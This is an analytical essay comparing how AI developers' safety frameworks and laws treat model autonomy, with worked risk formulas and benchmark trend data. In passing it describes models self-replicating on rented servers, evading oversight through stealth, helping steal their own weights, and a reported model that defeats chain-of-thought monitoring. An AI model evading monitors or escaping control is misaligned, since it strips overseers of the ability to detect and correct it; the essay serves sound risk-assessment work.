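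The research threshold is far higher than AI R&D-4. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

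Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". It also says it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold of that kind, and the current policy has no equivalent.

Version 3 also made the research threshold more important than the others. Anthropic calls a model that crosses it "highly capable," and guarantees outside review of a regular Risk Report only if the report covers such a model and is heavily redacted. Its commitments to delay development, which depend on what competitors are doing, also apply only to highly capable models. A general gain in agentic ability that did not speed up AI research would trigger neither the guaranteed review nor the commitments to delay.

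The list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Becoming much better at running long intrusions or frauds for a criminal would not by itself make a model cross any of the four thresholds. Anthropic says its usage policy and other work cover risks outside this policy, so it might still restrict such a model, but this policy would not require it to.

### Google: a domain that lasted less than nine months

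The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had separate domains for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The autonomy domain covered the misuse of models that can act flexibly and use tools over long periods and in many fields. Google reasoned that such a model's adaptability would "enable harmful activity via many means", and that the model could scale up the harm without running short of resources.

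This is an argument for treating autonomy as a multiplier, but Google attached it to a separate domain with one narrow threshold. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. A model that could run a fraud for weeks but not pay for its own servers would not have reached that level.

Google removed the autonomy domain in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), does not list the removal among its three key updates. Google explained in a footnote to the framework that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that autonomy needed no extra safeguards on deployment and that security at level 2 would be adequate.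 The levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND for how well a developer protects a model's weights.

The first reason is only partly convincing. Google's new section covered deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Its two levels depended on situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use the details of its deployment) and stealth (whether it can get around oversight). A model that could rent servers and sustain copies of itself, but hid poorly, would have crossed the 2024 threshold but neither of the 2025 ones. Google could reply that people would catch and stop such a model. That is reasonable for a model running on Google's computers, but less so for one that a criminal has stolen and wants to keep running.

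On misuse, Google published its conclusion but not the threat models behind it. Google recommended security level 2 for autonomy, as it did for its biological and cyber thresholds, so readers can learn little from the level. It treated autonomy differently by judging that it needed no extra safeguards on deployment, such as filters against misuse. That might have been right for a model that could barely pay for its own servers, but the argument is weaker for long-running agents in general, which the original domain was supposed to cover.

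Google has revised the framework twice more, as the table shows.

| Version | Autonomy or loss of control | AI research | Automated cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Acquires resources and sustains copies of itself on rented hardware | Speeds up algorithmic progress, for example threefold; or automates the whole research pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs | Own level: fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations |
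| 2.0, February 2025 | Two levels based on stealth and situational awareness | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate; or automates the pipeline at a competitive cost | Own level: drastically cuts the cost of such attacks, for example by automating them |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Exploratory misalignment levels, with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | No separate level |
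| 3.1, April 2026 | One "tracked" level, for stealth and situational awareness | Same as 3.0 | No separate level |

Before version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google justified its AI research capability levels mainly by the danger that someone else would get hold of a powerful model. In version 3.0, it added that these capabilities might indicate a greater ability to undermine human control, and might encourage developers to deploy models more widely and at higher risk. In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment and AI research into one domain. It set a lower "tracked" level, where misalignment might cause significant harm, and kept the "critical" levels, where the harm might be severe, for AI research.

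Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the research capabilities as a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for misuse, misalignment and wider social harms. Google therefore accepts that one ability can raise several kinds of risk, but it applies this idea to AI research, not autonomy. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a 2024 commentary, instead treated autonomy as possibly the broader category. It welcomed the research domain, especially if autonomy did not already cover it.

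Google still considers autonomy in its risk assessments. Version 3.1, like versions 1.0 and 2.0, treats agency and tool use as "cross-cutting capabilities" that Google has to evaluate, though it gives them no threshold of their own. Google also tries to give models suitable tools and computing power in its tests, and sets alert levels a little below its critical thresholds. Under version 3.1, it checks whether later training has materially changed a model, partly by looking at general benchmarks. A general gain in agentic ability could show up in those benchmarks and lead Google to repeat its domain tests.

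Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the tests find that it has reached none of the tracked or critical levels. This is the weak point, because modest rises in several domains would not count together. Google also makes these judgements itself. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

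The stealth level is at least relevant to current models. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's October 2026 model can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a reason to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

The other four large American developers each classify autonomy differently. The table covers their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have issued new texts since then, and some of these four companies may have too.

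| Developer | Where autonomy appears | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (February 2025) | "Advanced autonomy" is one of three tracked capabilities. It means completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. | Own category |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Automated AI research is one of three thresholds. A model reaches it by replacing human researchers and fully automating the development of dangerous frontier models. | Folded into AI research |
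| Meta (2025) | Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. One of its cyber scenarios is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. | No category; folded into cybersecurity |
| xAI (August 2025) | Loss of control is a category, but xAI measures it mainly by how often a model lies. | Absent as a capability |

Microsoft treats AI research as one example of autonomy, whereas Anthropic and Google use AI research largely in place of autonomy. Of the four, only Microsoft has categories that could register a model that got better at long expert tasks in general but no better at AI research.

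Amazon gives automated research its own threshold, but justifies it by what the resulting models could do, such as speeding up work on weapons and cyberattacks. That makes automated research a source of harm in Amazon's other two domains.

xAI's approach shows why a loss-of-control category does not necessarily cover autonomy. Its main criterion was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This measures propensity. A model could become far more capable of working alone without its score changing at all.

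### The EU code and California's SB 53

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires developers to assess four risks for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

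The code lists autonomy as a source of risk, separately from the four risks themselves. Developers have to consider these sources when they identify and analyse the risks. The list includes the capabilities to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools, self-replicate and automate AI research. It also includes the level of human oversight, which depends on how a model is deployed. The code therefore treats what a model can do and what it is allowed to do as separate sources of risk.

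This is the closest any of these texts comes to treating autonomy as a multiplier, since a source can contribute to any of the four risks. The code also links some forms of autonomy more closely to one risk, listing self-replication and autonomous AI development among the possible causes of loss of control. But developers set their risk tiers for the risks, not for the sources. For example, a developer has to consider autonomy in its cyber assessment, but the code doesn't specify how much a gain in autonomy should change the result.

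California's SB 53 works differently. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
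- evade the control of its developer or user.

Autonomy is irrelevant to the first item. The second requires it, so the definition covers a billion-dollar cyberattack by an unsupervised model but seems to exclude the same attack if a criminal closely directs the model. The third treats loss of control as a route to catastrophe whatever the model then does, as long as the harm is large enough.

Under the second item, a developer's cybersecurity duties could widen even if its models' hacking skills stay the same. As models become more autonomous, people will probably supervise them less, and more of the possible attacks will meet the legal definition. How much the duties widen depends on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. It is unclear, for example, whether an operator who picks the targets and checks on the model once a day provides it.

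SB 53 leaves developers to define their own capability thresholds, including any for autonomy, and describe them in a published framework. Anthropic handles the law's definitions in a separate compliance document, so the four thresholds in its main policy do not have to match them.

### AI research as a proxy for autonomy

Anthropic's research threshold formally covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because this probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. Anthropic adds that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

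These are good reasons. If models become dangerous in AI research first, a developer that monitors AI research gets a warning before the danger reaches biology or robotics. And if research automation leads to the other threats, it deserves a threshold even if it is a poor measure of autonomy.

Developers can also judge a model's ability to do AI research by its effect on their own work, which they can't do for most dangerous abilities. Google points out that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it can look at how much its models have sped up its own work, in addition to running evaluations. By contrast, a terrorist group might work harder than Google's evaluators to get biological help out of a model, so Google has to be conservative in those tests.

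The main objection is that a model could plausibly become very good at helping criminals run long operations without being good enough at research to speed it up. Extortion, fraud and many network intrusions depend on persisting, recovering from errors and keeping track of a plan. Frontier research needs these skills too, but it also needs judgement about which experiments are worth running, and METR found that models did worse on work that requires such judgement.

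The proxy therefore gives an early warning only if models cross the research threshold before their autonomy becomes dangerous in other domains. Anthropic's changes have made this less likely. Its first research thresholds included automating entry-level work, but a model now has to be able to replace the whole research staff or help to double the rate of progress. The higher threshold may be a better measure of runaway AI progress, but it gives a later warning of the other risks from autonomy.

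Measuring results instead of ability creates a further problem, because results depend on more than the model. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for ninefold progress overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, or $9^2 = 81$-fold progress. If a chip shortage cut progress without AI help to threefold a year and automated research brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate compared with progress without it, since $3^2 = 9$. But the overall rate would be no faster than before the shortage, so under its July 2026 clarification Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

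That is defensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. It makes much less sense as a measure of autonomy, because the chip shortage would slow Anthropic's research but do little to stop someone from using the same model to run a long intrusion.

The proxy can also fail in the other direction. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress could pass the doubling mark while models still work mostly as assistants, in which case passing it would be weak evidence of how long they could operate alone.

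This matters less if a developer also tracks cyber capabilities. Google and OpenAI have cyber thresholds, so a model that ran long attacks could cross those even if it contributed nothing to AI research. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity because of its unguided work on exploits, and didn't need any finding about AI research. The same skill in an Anthropic model would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

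## The theoretical argument, with a worked model

Whether a domain threshold detects a gain in autonomy depends on how autonomy adds to the risk in that domain. A simple formula can separate the ways it might do so and show which of them a capability test would detect. The risk numbers in the examples are illustrations, not estimates.

### The formula

Splitting each domain's risk into four factors gives a fuller version of the earlier equation for total risk, here measured as expected harm per year:

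$$R=R_0(a)+\sum_d N_d\,p_d\,H_d\,u_d$$

For each domain $d$, $N_d$ is the number of attempts per year to cause severe harm, $p_d$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if no safeguard stops it, $H_d$ is the harm from a success, and $u_d$ is the share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop. All four can depend on the model's autonomy, $a$, and its skill in the domain. As before, $R_0(a)$ is the risk that autonomy creates directly, mainly through loss of control.

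*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattack in nearly this form, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It splits the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, and assumes that an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. It also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, which amounts to setting $u_d$ to 1.

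Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor in one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks. For the other scenarios, a language model simulating five experts made the estimates. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. These results are tentative. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The benchmark scores also combine skill with autonomy, so the risk models cannot separate the two.

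The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This matters for thresholds because capability tests mostly measure the chance of success, and so leave out the factors on which expert judgement is least reliable.

The $R_0$ term may behave differently from the rest. Suppose each escaped copy of a model makes $r$ further copies, on average, before someone shuts it down. If $r$ is 0.8, one escape leads to an average of five copies in total, counting the original. If $r$ is 1.2, the number can keep growing until money or servers run out, or until defenders improve. A fairly small gain in ability could move a model from the first case to the second. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving autonomy its own threshold, because nothing in the other domains would indicate that the change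 was near.

### Success on long tasks

Suppose a model's 50% time horizon rises from 4 hours to 16. Consider three jobs that would take a skilled person 8, 40 and 160 hours, or roughly a day, a week and a month of work. The increase in the model's chance of success on each job depends on the shape of the curve relating success to task length.

The simplest curve comes from the constant failure rate that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The 50% horizon $h$ then acts as a half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

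$$p=2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Quadrupling the horizon changes the chance of success to its fourth root, so one in 10,000 becomes one in ten.

METR's logistic curve falls much more slowly on long tasks. Any two of a model's horizons determine the curve's slope. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These imply a slope of about 0.58 in METR's formula, or 0.4 per doubling of task length, so each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third.

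Ord has since moved away from the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve with a declining failure rate fits METR's data better. The curve can be written as $p=2^{-(t/h)^k}$. When $k$ is 1 it is the half-life model, and when $k$ is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of $k$ cluster around 0.6 for AI models. The figure for humans is about 0.37, so their success rates hold up better on very long tasks than those of a model with the same 50% horizon.

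The table applies all three curves to the same gain, from a 4-hour horizon to a 16-hour one.

| Length of job | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate ($k=0.6$) | Logistic curve with Opus 4.5's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 25% to 71% (2.8-fold) | 35% to 63% (1.8-fold) | 40% to 60% (1.5-fold) |
| 40 hours | 0.1% to 18% (180-fold) | 6% to 30% (4.8-fold) | 21% to 37% (1.8-fold) |
| 160 hours | One in a trillion to 0.1% (a billionfold) | 0.2% to 6% (36-fold) | 10% to 21% (2-fold) |

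The curves give similar results for a day-long task but very different ones for a month-long task. With a constant failure rate, the multiplier on success from quadrupling the horizon grows without limit as tasks get longer, while with the logistic curve it never exceeds about 2.25. But the logistic curve also starts from a much higher baseline, giving even the weaker model a one-in-ten chance of completing a month-long task, so a small multiplier does not necessarily mean a small risk.

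Opus 4.5 is a rather extreme choice for setting the slope, because its 80% horizon was so short compared with its 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each. With a slope of 1, at the steep end of what Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, the logistic multipliers would be 2, 3.1 and 3.7. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably flatten the curves too. METR tried a rough correction for these errors on Claude Opus 4.6, and the corrected horizons imply a slope of nearly 0.8. So even if the logistic form is right, the logistic column probably understates the multiplier somewhat.

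We can't tell from the data which form is right. In METR's comparison, the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. Ord notes that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and only slightly prefers the Weibull. Evidence is also limited at the lengths that matter most. In METR's (2026) suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours, so the 40-hour and 160-hour rows are extrapolations on any of the curves.

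### Why a flat average can hide a steep rise

The constant failure rate and the logistic curve may both be right, because a constant rate on each task can produce a logistic curve across many tasks. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have their own constant failure rate. Tasks with high failure rates drop out early, and those that remain at long lengths are the ones that suit the model. The average failure rate therefore seems to decline even though the rate on each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

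The difference matters for thresholds because a developer worries about particular attacks, not only the average one. Suppose there are three kinds of month-long attack, and a model's chances of completing them are 30%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a general gain cuts its failure rate on all three by a factor of four, the chances become 74%, 32% and 1%. The average rises only from 10% to 36%, but the second attack goes from unlikely to a serious threat. The third becomes a million times more likely to succeed but is still unlikely.

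Some evidence suggests that failure rates on a given task are closer to constant than the averages imply. Zhao used repeated runs of the same task in METR's data to compare the chance that two runs both succeed with the chance that one does. He found no sign that failure rates decline within a task, and for the five most capable models in METR's first release, the results pointed towards a rising rate. But this is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. In METR's newer release, the evidence of a rising rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Difficulty that grows faster than human working time could produce the same pattern.

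*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) takes a more direct approach by making the same kind of task longer. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Most of the others showed a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. The tasks were computer-generated, and a real intrusion mixes many kinds of steps. Still, a cliff would be worse for a developer than a constant rate, because an attack just beyond the old limit could go from nearly impossible to nearly certain with little warning.

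### Attempts and the labour of supervision

The billionfold rise in the table is between two attempts in which nobody helps the model. Few competent attackers would launch an attack with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Most would watch the model and correct its mistakes, which means much of the risk exists before the model can carry out an attack alone.

The gain then changes how much help the model needs. With a constant failure rate, the expected number of failures in a job is about $0.69\,t/h$. On the 160-hour job, that is 28 failures with a 4-hour horizon and 7 with a 16-hour horizon. If a skilled person can notice and repair each failure in about the same time, one operator can run four jobs on the better model with the labour that one job takes on the older model. Attempts per operator rise by at most fourfold. That is far less than a billionfold, but it is important because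 a test of whether the model succeeds would not detect it.

The number of actors can also rise. Only groups with an expert can carry out an operation that needs 28 expert repairs, but anyone can attempt one that needs none. The largest effect may therefore come when the last few repairs disappear. That depends on how many people are held back by lack of skill and how many by fear of arrest or lack of motive, which a capability test can't measure. In the models of Murray and colleagues, attempts per actor were never the main driver of change. The simulated experts cited the risk of detection by police and a shortage of infrastructure, and a more autonomous model doesn't necessarily remove either.

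Retrying makes the shape of the success curve matter even more. For an attacker who can make ten independent attempts at one target, the chance of at least one success on the 40-hour job goes from 90% to 99% with the logistic curve, and from 1% to 86% with a constant failure rate. These figures overstate the value of retrying if the same obstacle defeats every attempt, as it often does on METR's tasks.

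### Safeguards shared by every domain

Many safeguards protect several domains at once. A developer may use one system to monitor agents' actions and ban abusive accounts, and one set of defences around the weights. If these stop 99% of attempts in every domain, $u_d$ is 1%. If a gain in autonomy cut the share stopped to 98%, $u_d$ would rise to 2% and the risk would double in every domain, even if the model had learned nothing new about biology or hacking.

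Autonomy could weaken safeguards in several ways. An agent that works longer takes more actions, so it has more chances to come across a gap in the monitoring. It may also need fewer messages from its user, which leaves less for a filter to check. A model that helped someone steal its weights would remove nearly all of the developer's safeguards at once.

Better models could also reduce $u_d$ and $p_d$, because developers can use them as monitors and defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers do. It is unclear which side gains more from autonomy in general. Attackers may benefit first where defenders are slow to update their systems, while developers have an advantage when they can use a new model for monitoring before releasing it.

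Modest increases in all four factors can raise risk a lot because the factors multiply. If attempts, success, harm per success and the share that gets past safeguards each rose by half, risk would rise about fivefold ($1.5^4\approx5.1$). An evaluation that measured only success would show a rise of 50%.

### How thresholds can miss a joint rise

Suppose a developer tracks five domains and acts when the chance of severe harm in any one of them reaches 20% over some period. Real thresholds describe abilities instead of probabilities, and 20% would be far too much risk to tolerate, but large numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Now suppose a general gain in ability raises the chance in each domain from 5% to 15%. No domain reaches the threshold, so the developer takes no action.

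If the domains are independent, the chance of severe harm in at least one of them rises from 23% to 56%:

$$1-0.95^5\approx0.23,\qquad 1-0.85^5\approx0.56$$

Correlation changes these figures. At the extreme, where the same event causes harm in all five domains or in none, the chance of at least one harm is 5% before the gain and 15% after it. The chance of harm in all five domains after the gain is also 15%, compared with less than one in 10,000 if the harms are independent. In both cases, the expected number of domains with severe harm triples from 0.25 to 0.75.

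A shared safeguard would produce a result between these extremes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, each domain has a 60% chance of severe harm, and if it holds, each has a 10% chance. Each domain's overall chance is still 15%. Compared with independent domains, the chance of harm in at least one falls from 56% to 47%, but the chance of harm in three or more rises from about 3% to 8%. Neither change would be visible in the 15% figure for each domain. Correlation therefore weakens the claim that some disaster becomes more likely and strengthens the concern about several happening at once.

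Lowering each threshold to 10% would catch this particular rise, but it would also trigger costly safeguards whenever a single domain went slightly above 10%. It would still miss a joint rise to 9%, which makes the chance of at least one harm 38% if the domains are independent. The problem comes from testing each domain separately, so it would apply to any general improvement, not only to autonomy.

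### Do outcome thresholds already count autonomy?

The objection that good domain tests already include autonomy is strongest when a developer defines the threshold by an outcome, such as completing an attack from start to finish. A gain in autonomy then raises the test score, so counting it again would exaggerate the risk.

This is right about $p_d$, with some conditions. It works best in cybersecurity, where a realistic test can include most of the attack. But the test has to last about as long as the threat it represents. On an 8-hour test, the success rate would rise from 25% to 71% with a constant failure rate and from 40% to 60% with the logistic curve. A small test might not distinguish these results, although for a month-long attack the constant failure rate implies a billionfold rise and the logistic curve implies a doubling.

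Longer tests help, but they cost more and usually allow fewer runs. If a model fails all ten runs of a week-long attack, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Under the logistic curve, the model with a 4-hour horizon would have a 21% chance of completing the 40-hour job and about a 10% chance of failing all ten runs. Failing all ten runs is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, especially if attackers can make thousands of attempts.

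The objection also applies to only part of the formula. An outcome test would not normally measure how many more people could attempt the attack, how much supervision each attempt needs, or whether a shared safeguard has become weaker. A developer could include all these factors by defining outcomes more broadly, for instance as the expected number of successful attacks after release. But that would require estimates of attackers and safeguards, and the experts in the study by Murray and colleagues disagreed most about quantities of this kind.

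It also does not solve the five-domain problem. Even if every 15% in that example were accurate and fully included autonomy, the developer would still have no reason to act under a rule applied to one domain at a time.

### How much physical steps limit the gain

Physical work limits what a more autonomous model can add in some domains. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and laboratory technique, which better planning on a computer does not supply. If a plan has a physical step with a 10% chance of success, digital skill cannot raise the whole plan's chance above 10%.

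A physical step limits the level of risk but not necessarily the multiplier. Suppose a plan has nine digital steps and one physical step that succeeds 10% of the time. If the model's success rate on each digital step rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all nine rises from 13% to 39%. The chance of completing the whole plan rises from 1.3% to 3.9%, which is also a threefold increase. The multiplier shrinks only when the digital steps are already close to certain, because there is little left to improve.

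The limit on attempts is stronger. If a plan takes 400 hours of human labour and 300 of them are physical, the same people could make at most a third more attempts with a model doing all the digital work. This is a good reason to expect autonomy to have a smaller effect in biology than in fraud or hacking, at least while people do the laboratory work. Laboratory trials are needed to establish how much a model can raise the chance of success at the physical step by coaching a novice or controlling equipment.

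Physical limits also make the risk rise less in the five-domain example. If the need for physical work keeps two domains at 5% while the other three rise to 15%, the chance of at least one severe harm still rises from 23% to 45%, assuming the domains are independent.

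## Trend data: do gains arrive in several domains at once?

The five-domain example assumed that a general gain raises the risk in every domain at about the same time. Benchmark results broadly support this. Models that do well in one field tend to do well in others, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown at similar rates in several kinds of work. But part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at almost everything, and the benchmarks include very little biology.

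### One score for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places AI models on a single scale of general ability. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the research organisation builds the index from 41 benchmarks, and works out how hard each one is by comparing models that took several of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

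$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

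The same general gain can look different on two tests because their slopes differ. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model had made a breakthrough on puzzles and routine progress in machine learning.

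According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. That range spans about five or six months of progress.

The formula behind the index assumes that models have a single general ability, so the evidence for one comes from how well the formula fits, not from the index itself. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's index closely predicts its individual scores. It also describes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive, on tests ranging from graduate-level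 science questions to software repair.

Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely, but it is more relevant to autonomy. It has positive weights on agentic tests, such as doing office work in a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in a video game, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's were at the other, hence the name "Claudiness". If the component is real, a developer can improve a model's agentic abilities without improving its other abilities equally, and a question-and-answer biology test might not show the gain. The analysis also used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones, which may have made models look more alike than they are.

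Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large general component. In its "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In its "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be similar in both. Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

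If the link between domains is deep, training a model to be a better office assistant also makes it better at hacking, even if the developer doesn't intend that. If the link is contingent, the developer could leave hacking out of the training, and separate thresholds in safety frameworks would make more sense. The truth is probably in between, because skills such as recovering from errors are useful for both tasks, while knowledge of a particular kind of server is not.

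### Removing the time trend

Any two abilities that improve over time will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The small difference could reflect a general ability, but Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

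A simple calculation shows how much release dates alone could explain. Suppose a model's ability in each domain is a common time trend plus a deviation that is independent of its deviations in other domains. If the trend has variance $\sigma_t^2$ across the models tested and the deviations have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two domains is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

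With a trend of 14 points a year and releases spread evenly over two years, $\sigma_t$ is about 8 points. If $\sigma_e$ is 5.5 points, the correlation is 0.68, even though a model that is unusually good for its date in one domain is no more likely to be unusually good in another. If the releases were spread evenly over six months instead, the correlation would be only 0.12.

A better test would estimate how scores in each domain rise with release date, subtract that trend from each model's score, and check whether models above the trend in biology are also above it in cybersecurity. A strong correlation would mean that gains tend to come together within a model, while a weak one would suggest that the domains improve on a similar schedule for partly separate reasons. Epoch's published correlations do not adjust for release date.

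Even this test could miss the effect of autonomy. If growing autonomy drives the trend in every domain, subtracting the trend removes that effect. So a strong correlation would support a common factor, but a weak one would not rule it out.

Comparing models with the same general score is a rough version of the test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the index, but on METR's original task suite GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 49 minutes. On the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon was about one and a half times GPT-5's, and the uncertainty for Opus 4.5 is wide enough that the two could be equal. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds a more consistent pattern. Most generations of Claude did better at software and worse at mathematics than their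 general index would predict, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of it on mathematics.

The timing of the recent acceleration is better evidence of a common cause than the correlations are. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. Two unrelated trends could easily both rise for years, but they would be less likely to speed up in the same year. Both changes roughly coincided with developers introducing reasoning models and putting more effort into reinforcement learning. This change in training method may have raised many abilities at once, though developers could also have applied it to each kind of task separately.

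### Rates of improvement by domain

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate how quickly time horizons were growing in different kinds of work. The main source on cyberattacks is *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems.

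| Kind of work | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software (METR, 2025) | 50 to 200 minutes or more, at 50% success | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages (METR, 2025) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the row above |
| Driving a Tesla (METR, 2025) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI, November 2025 estimate) | Same growth at 50% and 80% success | 8 months |
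| Cyber tasks (AISI, February 2026 estimate) | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 80% success | 4.7 months |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use improved at a similar rate to the intellectual tasks but lagged them by about two years. Part of the lag may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which one benchmark's creators blamed for 75% of failures.

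These results are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, and where METR had only an overall score, it had to assume how quickly success falls with task length. On video questions, length barely predicted difficulty, so a time horizon was not meaningful. METR also did not test dangerous abilities, though it listed tests on software vulnerabilities and laboratory protocols among possible future experiments.

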